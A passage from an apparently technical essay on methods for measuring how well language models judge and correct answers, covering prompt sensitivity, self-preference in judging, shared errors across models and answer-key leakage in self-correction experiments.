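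The correlation also depends on the prompts. With three other pairs of generator and validator prompts, the untrained Gemma-2-2B had correlations of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.54 on the categories.

### How much the wording matters

The largest effects come from ambiguous questions. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with the same questions using "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with "incorrect" and "invalid", but 17.5% with "not correct" and "not valid". People often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, so a model that answers yes may mean that the statement is correct, in which case the wording is at least partly at fault. Across five wordings without negation, average accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

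*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges, which all marked the same 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult questions. The table gives the average gap between two judges that differ in only one respect. In the last column, leniency is the share of a judge's mistakes that are false acceptances.

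| What differs | Accuracy | Verdicts changed | Verdicts changed on 47 ambiguous answers | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the prompt | 0.4 points | 2.5% | 17.5% | 18.1 points |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 13.5% | 2.3 points |
| Model | 1.2 points | 4.1% | 36.5% | 23.2 points |

Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Leniency fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. This is a small change in absolute terms, because a judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes only 21 mistakes in 600 answers, so false acceptances would fall from about 17 to about 11.

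The prompt may still have a substantial effect on how well a model judges answers. These judges were given the reference answer, which makes the task much easier than judging from their own knowledge. The researchers also took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, as they did for 553 of the answers, so mistakes that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

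In a separate task, the same models rated how toxic sentences were. Changing the numerical scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The change also affected which model looked best. Across twelve combinations of prompt and scale, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four and ninth in two.

### A fair search over prompts

Experimenters can usually take the generation prompt from an established benchmark, where other people have refined it and developers have tuned their models to answer such questions. They often have to write the judging prompt themselves. A low judging score may therefore reflect a poor prompt, as the two-step prompt of Andrade and colleagues illustrates. It raised the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.5% to 82%, which is enough to turn a measured gap of −5 points into +2.5. (A weak generation prompt has the opposite effect and makes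 judging look better.)

A fair comparison gives generating and judging the same number of candidate prompts, the same number of worked examples and the same allowance for reasoning. The prompt search has to be run separately for each model, since a wording that suits one may not suit another. Each judging prompt needs to be tested with the candidate answers in every order, or at least a balanced set of orders. Otherwise the search may select a prompt that happens to favour the position of the right answers. The search should also select for balanced accuracy, or another score that can't be raised by giving the same verdict every time, and handle missing verdicts by a rule fixed in advance.

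The experimenter should choose the prompts on one set of questions and measure the gap on another. If ten judging prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, each score measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best of ten independent scores would be nearly 5 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts use the same questions, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. But if the experimenter tries ten prompts for judging and only one for generation, all of the inflation goes into the measured gap. Reporting the scores for every prompt would let readers see whether the sign of the gap depends on the wording.

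## Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

If a model always writes the answer it assigns the highest probability and, as a judge, accepts only that answer, it will accept everything it writes, right or wrong. On its own answers, it is then no better than a judge that accepts every answer, however accurate the model is. But it would reject the answer "Lyon" from another model whenever it assigns the highest probability to "Paris".

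Real models are less consistent than this, partly because most of them generate words with some randomness. But the errors a model writes are always selected for being at least somewhat plausible to that model. This may help explain why, in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted its own errors nearly twice as often as GPT-4o's hard wrong answers.

An experimenter who compares a judge's score on its own answers with its score on another model's answers changes four things at once.

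- Difficulty of the errors: some authors' mistakes are harder for any judge to reject, especially those of stronger models.
- Shared blind spots: a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later accept it. Another model may have the same false belief.
- Place in the conversation: a chat model's input shows which words came from the user and which from the model. A model may examine a user's words more closely than identical words in its own turn.
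- Familiar style: a judge may favour wording and layout like its own, even when the content is no better.

These confounds also need different remedies. Moving an answer to a new conversation takes it out of the judge's own turn, but the judge will still accept Sydney as correct. Rewriting the answer in neutral prose removes the familiar style but not the false belief. Using another model as judge helps with the false belief only if that model does not share it.

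### Every judge rates every generator's errors

A crossed design can separate how hard a model's errors are to spot from the effect of a model judging its own answers. The experimenter collects wrong answers from several models, then shows each answer to every model in a new conversation, without saying which model wrote it.

The analysis uses odds instead of percentages. A judge that accepts 80% of answers accepts four for every one it rejects, so its odds of accepting are 4. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the statistical model is

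logit P(accept) = judge term + generator term + own-answer term.

The judge term measures how readily a judge accepts wrong answers in general. The generator term measures how readily judges in general accept a generator's wrong answers. The own-answer term applies only when the judge and the generator are the same model. Adding logits multiplies odds, so exponentiating the own-answer term gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if judging one's own answers makes no difference.

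Suppose two models, A and B, judge each other's wrong answers and their own. (These numbers are invented.)

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) |
| Judge B accepts | 50% (odds 1) | 20% (odds 0.25) |

Judge A accepts its own errors 30 points more often than B's, which looks like a strong bias towards itself. But judge B also accepts A's errors 30 points more often than B's. With two models, the own-answer odds ratio is

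√[(4 × 0.25) / (1 × 1)] = 1,

so neither judge favours its own errors. A's errors are just harder to reject.

Now suppose judge B accepts 50% of its own errors instead of 20%, while judge A stays the same. The odds ratio is now √[(4 × 1) / (1 × 1)] = 2. According to the model, both judges favour themselves, although only A appears to from the raw differences of +30 points for A and zero for B. Judging its own answer doubles each judge's odds of accepting, and A's errors also have twice the odds of acceptance that B's have. These two effects combine to produce judge A's 30-point difference, but they cancel out for judge B.

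Two models give only four numbers, which is enough to estimate one own-answer term shared by both judges. Estimating a separate term for each judge takes at least three models.

The own-answer term still combines blind spots with a preference for familiar style. It can also reflect question difficulty, because all of a judge's own errors are on questions it failed, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer.

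### Three models and their olympiad proofs

The self-judging results in *Hard2Verify* show why the generator term matters. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of their own proofs and of the other two models' proofs. Gemini seems to judge its own proofs more leniently. Pandit and colleagues found that it accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and that it rejected wrong steps least often in its own proofs.

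However, GPT-5 also rejected wrong steps least often in Gemini's proofs, and more often in its own. Gemini's mistakes were therefore hard for both strong judges to catch, which could explain some or all of Gemini's trouble with them. Claude's results are less informative here because it accepted more than half of the wrong steps across the benchmark.

The marking rules also widen the gap between the models' judging and writing scores when they marked their own proofs. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the fourth is wrong, and all the later ones depend on it. The model then wrote 30% of its steps correctly, and a judge that accepts every step also scores 30%. A judge that spots the mistake and rejects every step from there on scores 100%, so finding one mistake raises its score by 70 points. Locating the mistake is harder than rejecting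 wrong steps. GPT-5 rejected 79% of wrong steps across all the proofs, but when asked for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63% of the flawed proofs.

### Six models and their errors on medical images

*Verification Mirage* applied the crossed design on a much larger scale, with six openly available models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions from five datasets, and every model judged all of them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The regression had the three terms above, plus terms for the dataset, the question, the individual answer and each question-judge pair.

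All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts half of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of comparable errors of its own, and 8.53 means 90%.

Question difficulty probably explains only part of this. On average, more than four of the six models had failed each question, so the judges' own errors and the other models' errors came largely from the same questions. The term for each question and judge also absorbs at least some of the remaining difference.

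A model that simply favours its own answers would favour both the correct and the incorrect ones. To test this, the researchers drew 1,200 answers, half of them correct, in equal numbers from each model and dataset, and had all six models judge them. The last two columns below show how many percentage points more often a judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment for the judge, the generator and the dataset.

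| Judge | Own-answer odds ratio, full set of errors | Own wrong answers, smaller test | Own correct answers, smaller test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |
| Average | | +17.6 | +10.5 |

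The researchers concluded that general self-preference can't fully explain the effect, because the effect was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). That conclusion is reasonable, but the preference for correct answers is still more than half as large as the preference for wrong ones. Much of the difference also comes from one model, Gemma 4, without which the average difference is 3.3 points. On the odds scale, no single judge showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

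A judge may prefer its own correct answers because it agrees with them, rather than because of their style. If it accepts whatever it believes, it will accept both its right and wrong answers more often than other models' answers. The test therefore can't separate self-agreement from a preference for familiar wording.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the models have blind spots. The models answered questions again without seeing their first answers. Of 1,503 wrong first answers, 76% were followed by the same error or a compatible one, and only 8% by a correct answer. Hiding the first answer removes its wording and any pressure to agree with it, so those can't be the main reasons for repeating the error.

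The researchers had more success when they made the judge check a specific detail. The model first answers the question afresh. It then writes a question about the detail in the image that would decide between its new answer and the one being judged, and looks at the image given only that question. Finally, it decides which of the two answers, now unlabelled, fits what it saw. Compared with the two-step prompt of Andrade and colleagues, this method reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 59% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from 57.8% to 61.2%. The judge is still weak, but the result shows that a model can reject some of its own errors.

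### Judges from the same family and from other families

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may also share blind spots. Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families. They tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science. They treated a base model and its post-trained version (one with further training to follow instructions or reason) as members of different families.

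Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the answers the judge accepts, was smallest when models judged their own answers. It was slightly larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

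The researchers then measured how similar two models' solutions were. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the similarity of the two models' lists over all the problems. The 12 models formed 24 pairs within families and 108 between families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Between families, the gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

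These results are consistent with shared blind spots, but differences in how often the answers are correct would produce some of the same pattern. Filtering improves accuracy less when most answers are already correct, as they are when a strong model judges its own. Answers from other model families include many from weaker models, so there are more errors to remove. Filtering would therefore help less with the strong model's own answers even if it judged all answers the same way, regardless of which model wrote them.

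How often a judge accepts wrong answers doesn't depend on the base rate of correct answers, but it does depend on how hard the errors are to reject, and a strong judge's own errors are usually hard to reject. Similarity is also confounded with model strength, since two strong models that solve most problems tend to write similar solutions. Lu and colleagues had every judge rate the same set of solvers, so they could fit a term for each judge and each solver. That would show how much of the effect of family and similarity remains after accounting for differences between individual models.

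In the Qwen3 family, post-training improved solving accuracy by 35%, reduced the gain from self-judging and increased the gain from judging other families. A higher base rate of correct answers would explain the smaller gain from self-judging, and so would the models checking their work while solving. But post-trained models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Neither factor would directly explain that, though errors that were harder to detect might.

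### The same error in a different turn

The best way to isolate the effect of an error's position in the conversation is to move the error without changing it. Tsui did this in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) with 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before answering. In one condition, the error was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words were at the end of the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right final answer.

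| Source of the errors | Number | Model's own turn | User's message | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 286 | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics, with inserted errors | 1,313 | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Model-written mathematics, with genuine errors | 448 | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

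For the school mathematics in the table, this is 1 − 18/88, or about 79%. It averaged 64.5% across the models and datasets. (This is a narrower use of "blind spot" than a false belief. These models could correct most of the errors when a user appeared to have written them.)

The judges did not write these errors, so the result does not depend on how plausible the models found them. But Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A model has to start a reply when the error is in a user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, it may already have given an answer, and nobody has asked it to check. In one example, a model whose turn contained "The answer is 3" stopped there. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the blind spot, so often the model only needed a prompt to continue.

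The speaker does seem to matter somewhat. Tsui measured how a model's internal activity differed between the two conditions, then used that difference to shift the activity towards its state when a user has made the error. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on the school mathematics from 2% to as much as 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message.

Models that reason at length had little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting errors in their own turn than in a user's message. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contain many examples of mistakes followed by corrections, while ordinary training data contain almost none. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, but also made it somewhat worse at correcting errors in a user's message. Most leading models now reason before they answer,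 so the blind spot is probably smaller in current practice than the headline figure.

Tsui's results on naturally occurring errors are more relevant to self-judging. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model that made it, in a user's message. The models corrected only 4–11% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10% of its own mathematical errors from one benchmark, or 12% without the hardest problems. These problems differ from the ones with inserted errors, so the comparison with the 65% rate is rough. Still, moving a model's own mistake from its turn to the user's evidently does little to help the model correct it if the model still treats it as correct.

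### A new conversation or a new reviewer

People who want a model's work checked can ask the same model in the same conversation, ask it in a new one, or ask a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Reviewers listed the problems they found. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of the share of findings that matched a planted error and the share of planted errors found. The ranges for the other models cover reviews with and without the original request.

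| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude, new conversation | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0–27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8–29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3% |

None of the other reviewers in the table differed significantly from Claude reviewing in a new conversation. This doesn't show that they were equally good, because there were only 30 pieces of work.

Combining reviews from different models made a clearer difference. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. So the mixed pair may have done better than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the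 two models missed different errors.

The overlap between reviews gives some evidence that different models miss different errors. On average, two Claude reviews in new conversations shared 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds.

The scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, and in the first run 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in new conversations were in English. Song also excluded one of the three same-conversation runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

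A more basic limitation is that Claude inserted the errors on purpose, so they were not mistakes it believed. The experiment can show whether a model overlooks flaws in familiar work or in a familiar conversation, but not whether it overlooks its own misconceptions. Other models might have a larger advantage if the comparison were repeated with errors Claude had made by accident.

### Different models share wrong answers

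A model is a good judge of another model's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they coincided about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models.

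*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

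Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it would have chosen the same one, and also fails half of the questions the generator got wrong.

| How often they choose the same wrong option when both fail | Wrong answers the judge accepts | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (random errors) | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 87% | 44% | 56% |

A model judging its own answers this way would accept every wrong one, so another model is still a much better judge. But an experimenter who assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect a TNR of 83% and could get 56%.

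Multiple-choice exams probably overstate how much models' errors overlap. A list with one tempting wrong answer leads many models to the same mistake, while models that write their own answers can be wrong in many more ways. Faulty answer keys also overstate the overlap, because every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same error. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so errors caused by the key would form a larger share of their total and make them look more alike.

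Other models do supply some information that the answering model lacks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an answer and calculated that model's perplexity, which is high when it assigns the answer's words low probability. On MMLU, the second model's perplexity predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, while the answering model's uncertainty about its next word had an AUROC of only 0.59. Among models of similar size, OLMo-7B's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.60, and Qwen-7B's perplexity on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.90.

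The advantage of using a second model depended on the task and on the pair of models. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own perplexity predicted its errors better than Qwen-7B's did (AUROC 0.89 versus 0.77). A judge is most likely to miss the mistakes it shares with the model it judges. Before using one model to judge another, an experimenter can therefore have both answer questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

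## Correct answers leaking into self-correction experiments

In a self-correction experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and revises it, sometimes several times. The experimenter then compares the accuracy of the first and last answers. A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that the model recognised its own errors.

Suppose a model gets a share b of the questions right at first, and that revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share g of the right ones. Then

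accuracy after revision = b + (1 − b) × f − b × g.

If b is 70% and f and g are both 20%, accuracy falls from 70% to 70 + 6 − 14 = 62%. The model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 20% of its right ones, but it starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

### Stopping when the answer is right

Some experimenters use the answer key as an oracle label, ending the loop as soon as the model's answer matches it. The model never revises a right answer, so g is zero and accuracy can't fall. The model in the example would reach 76%. The answer key replaces the model as judge, with a TPR and TNR of 100%, so the experiment measures only how often the model gets a question right when it has more attempts.

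Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) exposed this problem in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They first reproduced the gains that earlier papers had reported, using those papers' prompts and the correct labels to decide when to stop the loop. Then they removed the labels. In each round, the model had to find problems with its previous answer and then improve it.

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, oracle stopping | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
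|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step trivia | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

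Every score rose with oracle stopping and was below its starting value after two rounds without it. Some of the GPT-4 changes amount to only a few questions, because the researchers used only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for the trivia). The rise from 95.5% to 97.5%, for example, is four questions.

GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1% means that it abandoned at least half of its right answers in a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a model looking for problems easily switches to one of them. The review prompt probably contributed to the fall, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. The researchers tried other review prompts on the mathematics problems, but accuracy still didn't improve.

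### Random guessing with an answer key

CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so the effect of random revision under the same stopping rule is easy to calculate. GPT-3.5 initially gets 24.2% of its answers wrong. Suppose a random guesser takes over and never repeats an option.

1. In round one, four untried options remain for each wrong answer. The guesser fixes a quarter of the errors, or 6.05 points, and accuracy rises to 81.85%.
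2. In round two, three options remain. The guesser fixes a third of the remaining 18.15%, which is again 6.05 points, and accuracy reaches 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues report the same baseline. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by fixing 57% of its errors, compared with 50% for the guesser. GPT-4 fixed only 19% of its errors and ended at 85.5%, while guessing would have brought it to 91.0%. After four rounds the guesser scores 100%. The guesser has one advantage over the models because it always drops a rejected answer, while a model may review its answer and keep it.

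Mathematics problems have no list of options, but a model can still try again. If its attempts are independent, a loop with oracle stopping, which ends at the first correct answer or after N attempts, succeeds as often as a perfect judge choosing among N answers. Experimenters who use oracle stopping should therefore compare the result with N fresh attempts checked by the same oracle, to see whether reviewing the earlier answer helped.

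### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Oracle stopping is the most obvious leak, but there are others. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes a critic as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns feedback. Information about the correct answer leaks whenever the feedback also depends on the answer key.

The experimenter may, for example, ask the model to review only answers known to be wrong. The model then can't make a correct answer wrong, so its best policy is to change every answer. This is a reasonable way to study correction by itself, as Tsui did with planted errors, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have noticed the errors.

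In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured how much this one bit of information helps, using 709 four-option mathematics questions. Models reviewed their answers either without help or with a message revealing whether each answer was correct, but not what the correct answer was. A model that drops a wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will fix 33.3% of its errors.

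| Model | First answers right | Right after unaided review | Errors fixed after a message that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did better than random guessing. Guessing would have brought Mistral's accuracy to 83.3%, so its rise to 77.6% with the oracle's messages is not evidence of successful self-correction. All the models did better with the oracle than without it, but much of that gain, especially for the weaker models, came from the messages confirming right answers. The models kept 97–99.9% of the answers confirmed as right.

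### Knowing where the error is

An experimenter can also tell the model which step of its solution contains the first mistake. This reveals that the solution contains a mistake and that every earlier step is sound. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically and following objects as people swap them. People marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the five kinds, and a program marked most of the fifth. The human markers had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

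GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first mistake, and it got only 53% right. When the researchers told the model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, accuracy improved on all five kinds of problem. They concluded that models are poor at finding mistakes but good at correcting them. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but "correcting" overstates what the model did. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a sound beginning takes the same skill as solving the problem in the first place.

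Tyen and colleagues also showed that a small classifier trained on other kinds of problems found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. A developer could use such a classifier without having the correct answers.

A reference solution is less help in locating errors than one would expect. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution along with a correct one, and they still struggled to find the student's first mistake. A student may use a different method, so comparing the two solutions line by line isn't enough. A reference solution is enough for the simpler task of judging whether a final answer is right, because the model can just compare the two answers.

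### Searching for a critique that works

A model can also write many critiques of an answer, and the experimenter can keep the first one that a truth-checker accepts. One of the synthetic tasks in Saunders and colleagues shows why this is a problem. The model adds two six-digit numbers, and a valid critique names a wrong digit and its correct value. The sum has at most seven digits, and each could have nine other values, so there are at most 63 possible critiques of an answer of the right length. If the answer is wrong, at least one of them is valid, so a program that tried them in random order would always find an error without doing any arithmetic.

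The search inflates the result more when it tries more critiques. With one wrong digit, a single random critique has a 1 in 63 chance of being valid, while the best of 32 has about an even chance. Letting the model pick its own best critique avoids the leak. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to score how helpful a critique is, and that score doesn't require an answer key.

### Instructions that arrive late

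Sometimes the review prompt reveals a task requirement that the first prompt left unclear. Self-Refine, an influential method from 2023, was tested on CommonGen-Hard, where the model writes a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them. In the review step, the model was asked which concepts were missing. Concept coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%.

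Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included *all* of the concepts. With GPT-3.5, coverage was 81.8% on the first attempt, and applying Self-Refine's revision procedure to those texts lowered it to 75.1%. Self-Refine's original gain therefore seems to have come from stating a requirement that the first prompt had left out, and including it from the start achieved more with a single call.

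This kind of confound is common. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves from their own feedback on general tasks under fair conditions. One well-known method used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, and another told the model whether its answer matched the key. Several studies of harmful text asked the model for harmless writing only at the review stage. In some of Self-Refine's tests, the examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, but those in the review prompt were correct.

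Review prompts can also make self-correction look worse than it is. Tao and colleagues' review prompt asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier answer. When rating film reviews from 1 to 10, all five models became less accurate after revision. A neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, led to far fewer revisions and a smaller drop in accuracy.

### The same number of answers

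Even without any leak, revision takes extra calls to the model, which could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine answers per question, debate got 83.0% of the school mathematics problems right and majority voting got 88.2%. If anything, this comparison favours debate, because the debaters read each other's answers and so process more text for the same number of replies.

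A majority vote combines several answers without judging any of them. If debate only beats a single answer, the improvement may come from having several attempts, so it isn't evidence that the criticism was useful. Kamoi and colleagues require a comparison with baselines such as majority voting, using a similar amount of computation, before claiming that self-correction is better than other methods.

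### What newer models do without help

Most of the models in Tao and colleagues' study could tell their right and wrong answers apart to some extent. On the four-option questions, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Yet their accuracy hardly changed, because they often replaced one wrong answer with another. For four of the five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering again, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same general pattern. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the long solutions of reasoning models and found that final accuracy depended mostly on the first answer the model reached. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones.

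Tao and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model can't become less uncertain about the answer without new information. That is too strong as a general rule. A person who checks a long multiplication receives no new information but still catches mistakes, because checking takes work they hadn't done before.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found gains of this kind without using an answer key during revision. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model has to make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. The model can check its choices by substituting them into the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

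| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The SAT gains are convincing evidence of self-correction. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the formulas, and for two of the models it never did.

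On the exam, the revised answers look more like fresh guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% of the questions right at first and 13.5% after revision, but only 2.5% right both times. It lost more than three quarters of its initial right answers, and gained slightly more new ones than it lost. If the two answers had been independent, about 1.5% (11.0% × 13.5%) would have been right both times. Only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite improved significantly on the exam. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with majority voting, so even those gains may come from the extra attempt.

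On a third benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the gain was larger for problem types whose answers two other language models rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). This fits the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that self-correction worked when a response, such as a list of politicians born in New York, could be split into parts that are easy to check.

### A decent judge can still do damage

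Samanta and colleagues tested the same correction method with and without an oracle, using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model writes its solution one step at a time. If a verifier rejects the solution, the model names the first wrong step, goes back to the step before it and continues from there. With an oracle as verifier, accuracy was 20–40% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but part of this gain came from the method's format for writing solutions, before any correction.

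When each model verified its own solutions, it accepted 67% of the right ones and rejected 68% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of about 68%, which is clearly better than chance. But the loop made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. By the formula above, revision at those rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of a model's initial answers are right.

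A judge with those rates would still be useful as a filter. But in a revision loop, the model rewrites correct answers that the judge rejects, and rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the model can then produce a better one. An experiment that measures judging ability by the gain from self-correction may therefore fail to detect it.

Samanta and colleagues got a net gain by adding a safeguard that returns to the first answer if the model can't locate the error or runs out of attempts. The method uses no oracle when it runs, but the researchers chose this rule after seeing which ways of ending the process turned the most correct answers wrong. A test on new benchmarks would show how well the rule generalises.

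Revision can also raise the score by fixing an answer's format. If the grader couldn't read the first answer but can read the second, the score rises even though the model hasn't corrected its reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models. Its own procedure stops when the answer no longer changes, which is a legitimate rule because it doesn't use the correct answer.

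### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can use correct answers in training without invalidating the test, provided that the model has no access to them when it is tested. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Google's Gemini models. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on competition mathematics when it revised its answers. (The review prompt, which suggested that there might be an error, may have contributed.)

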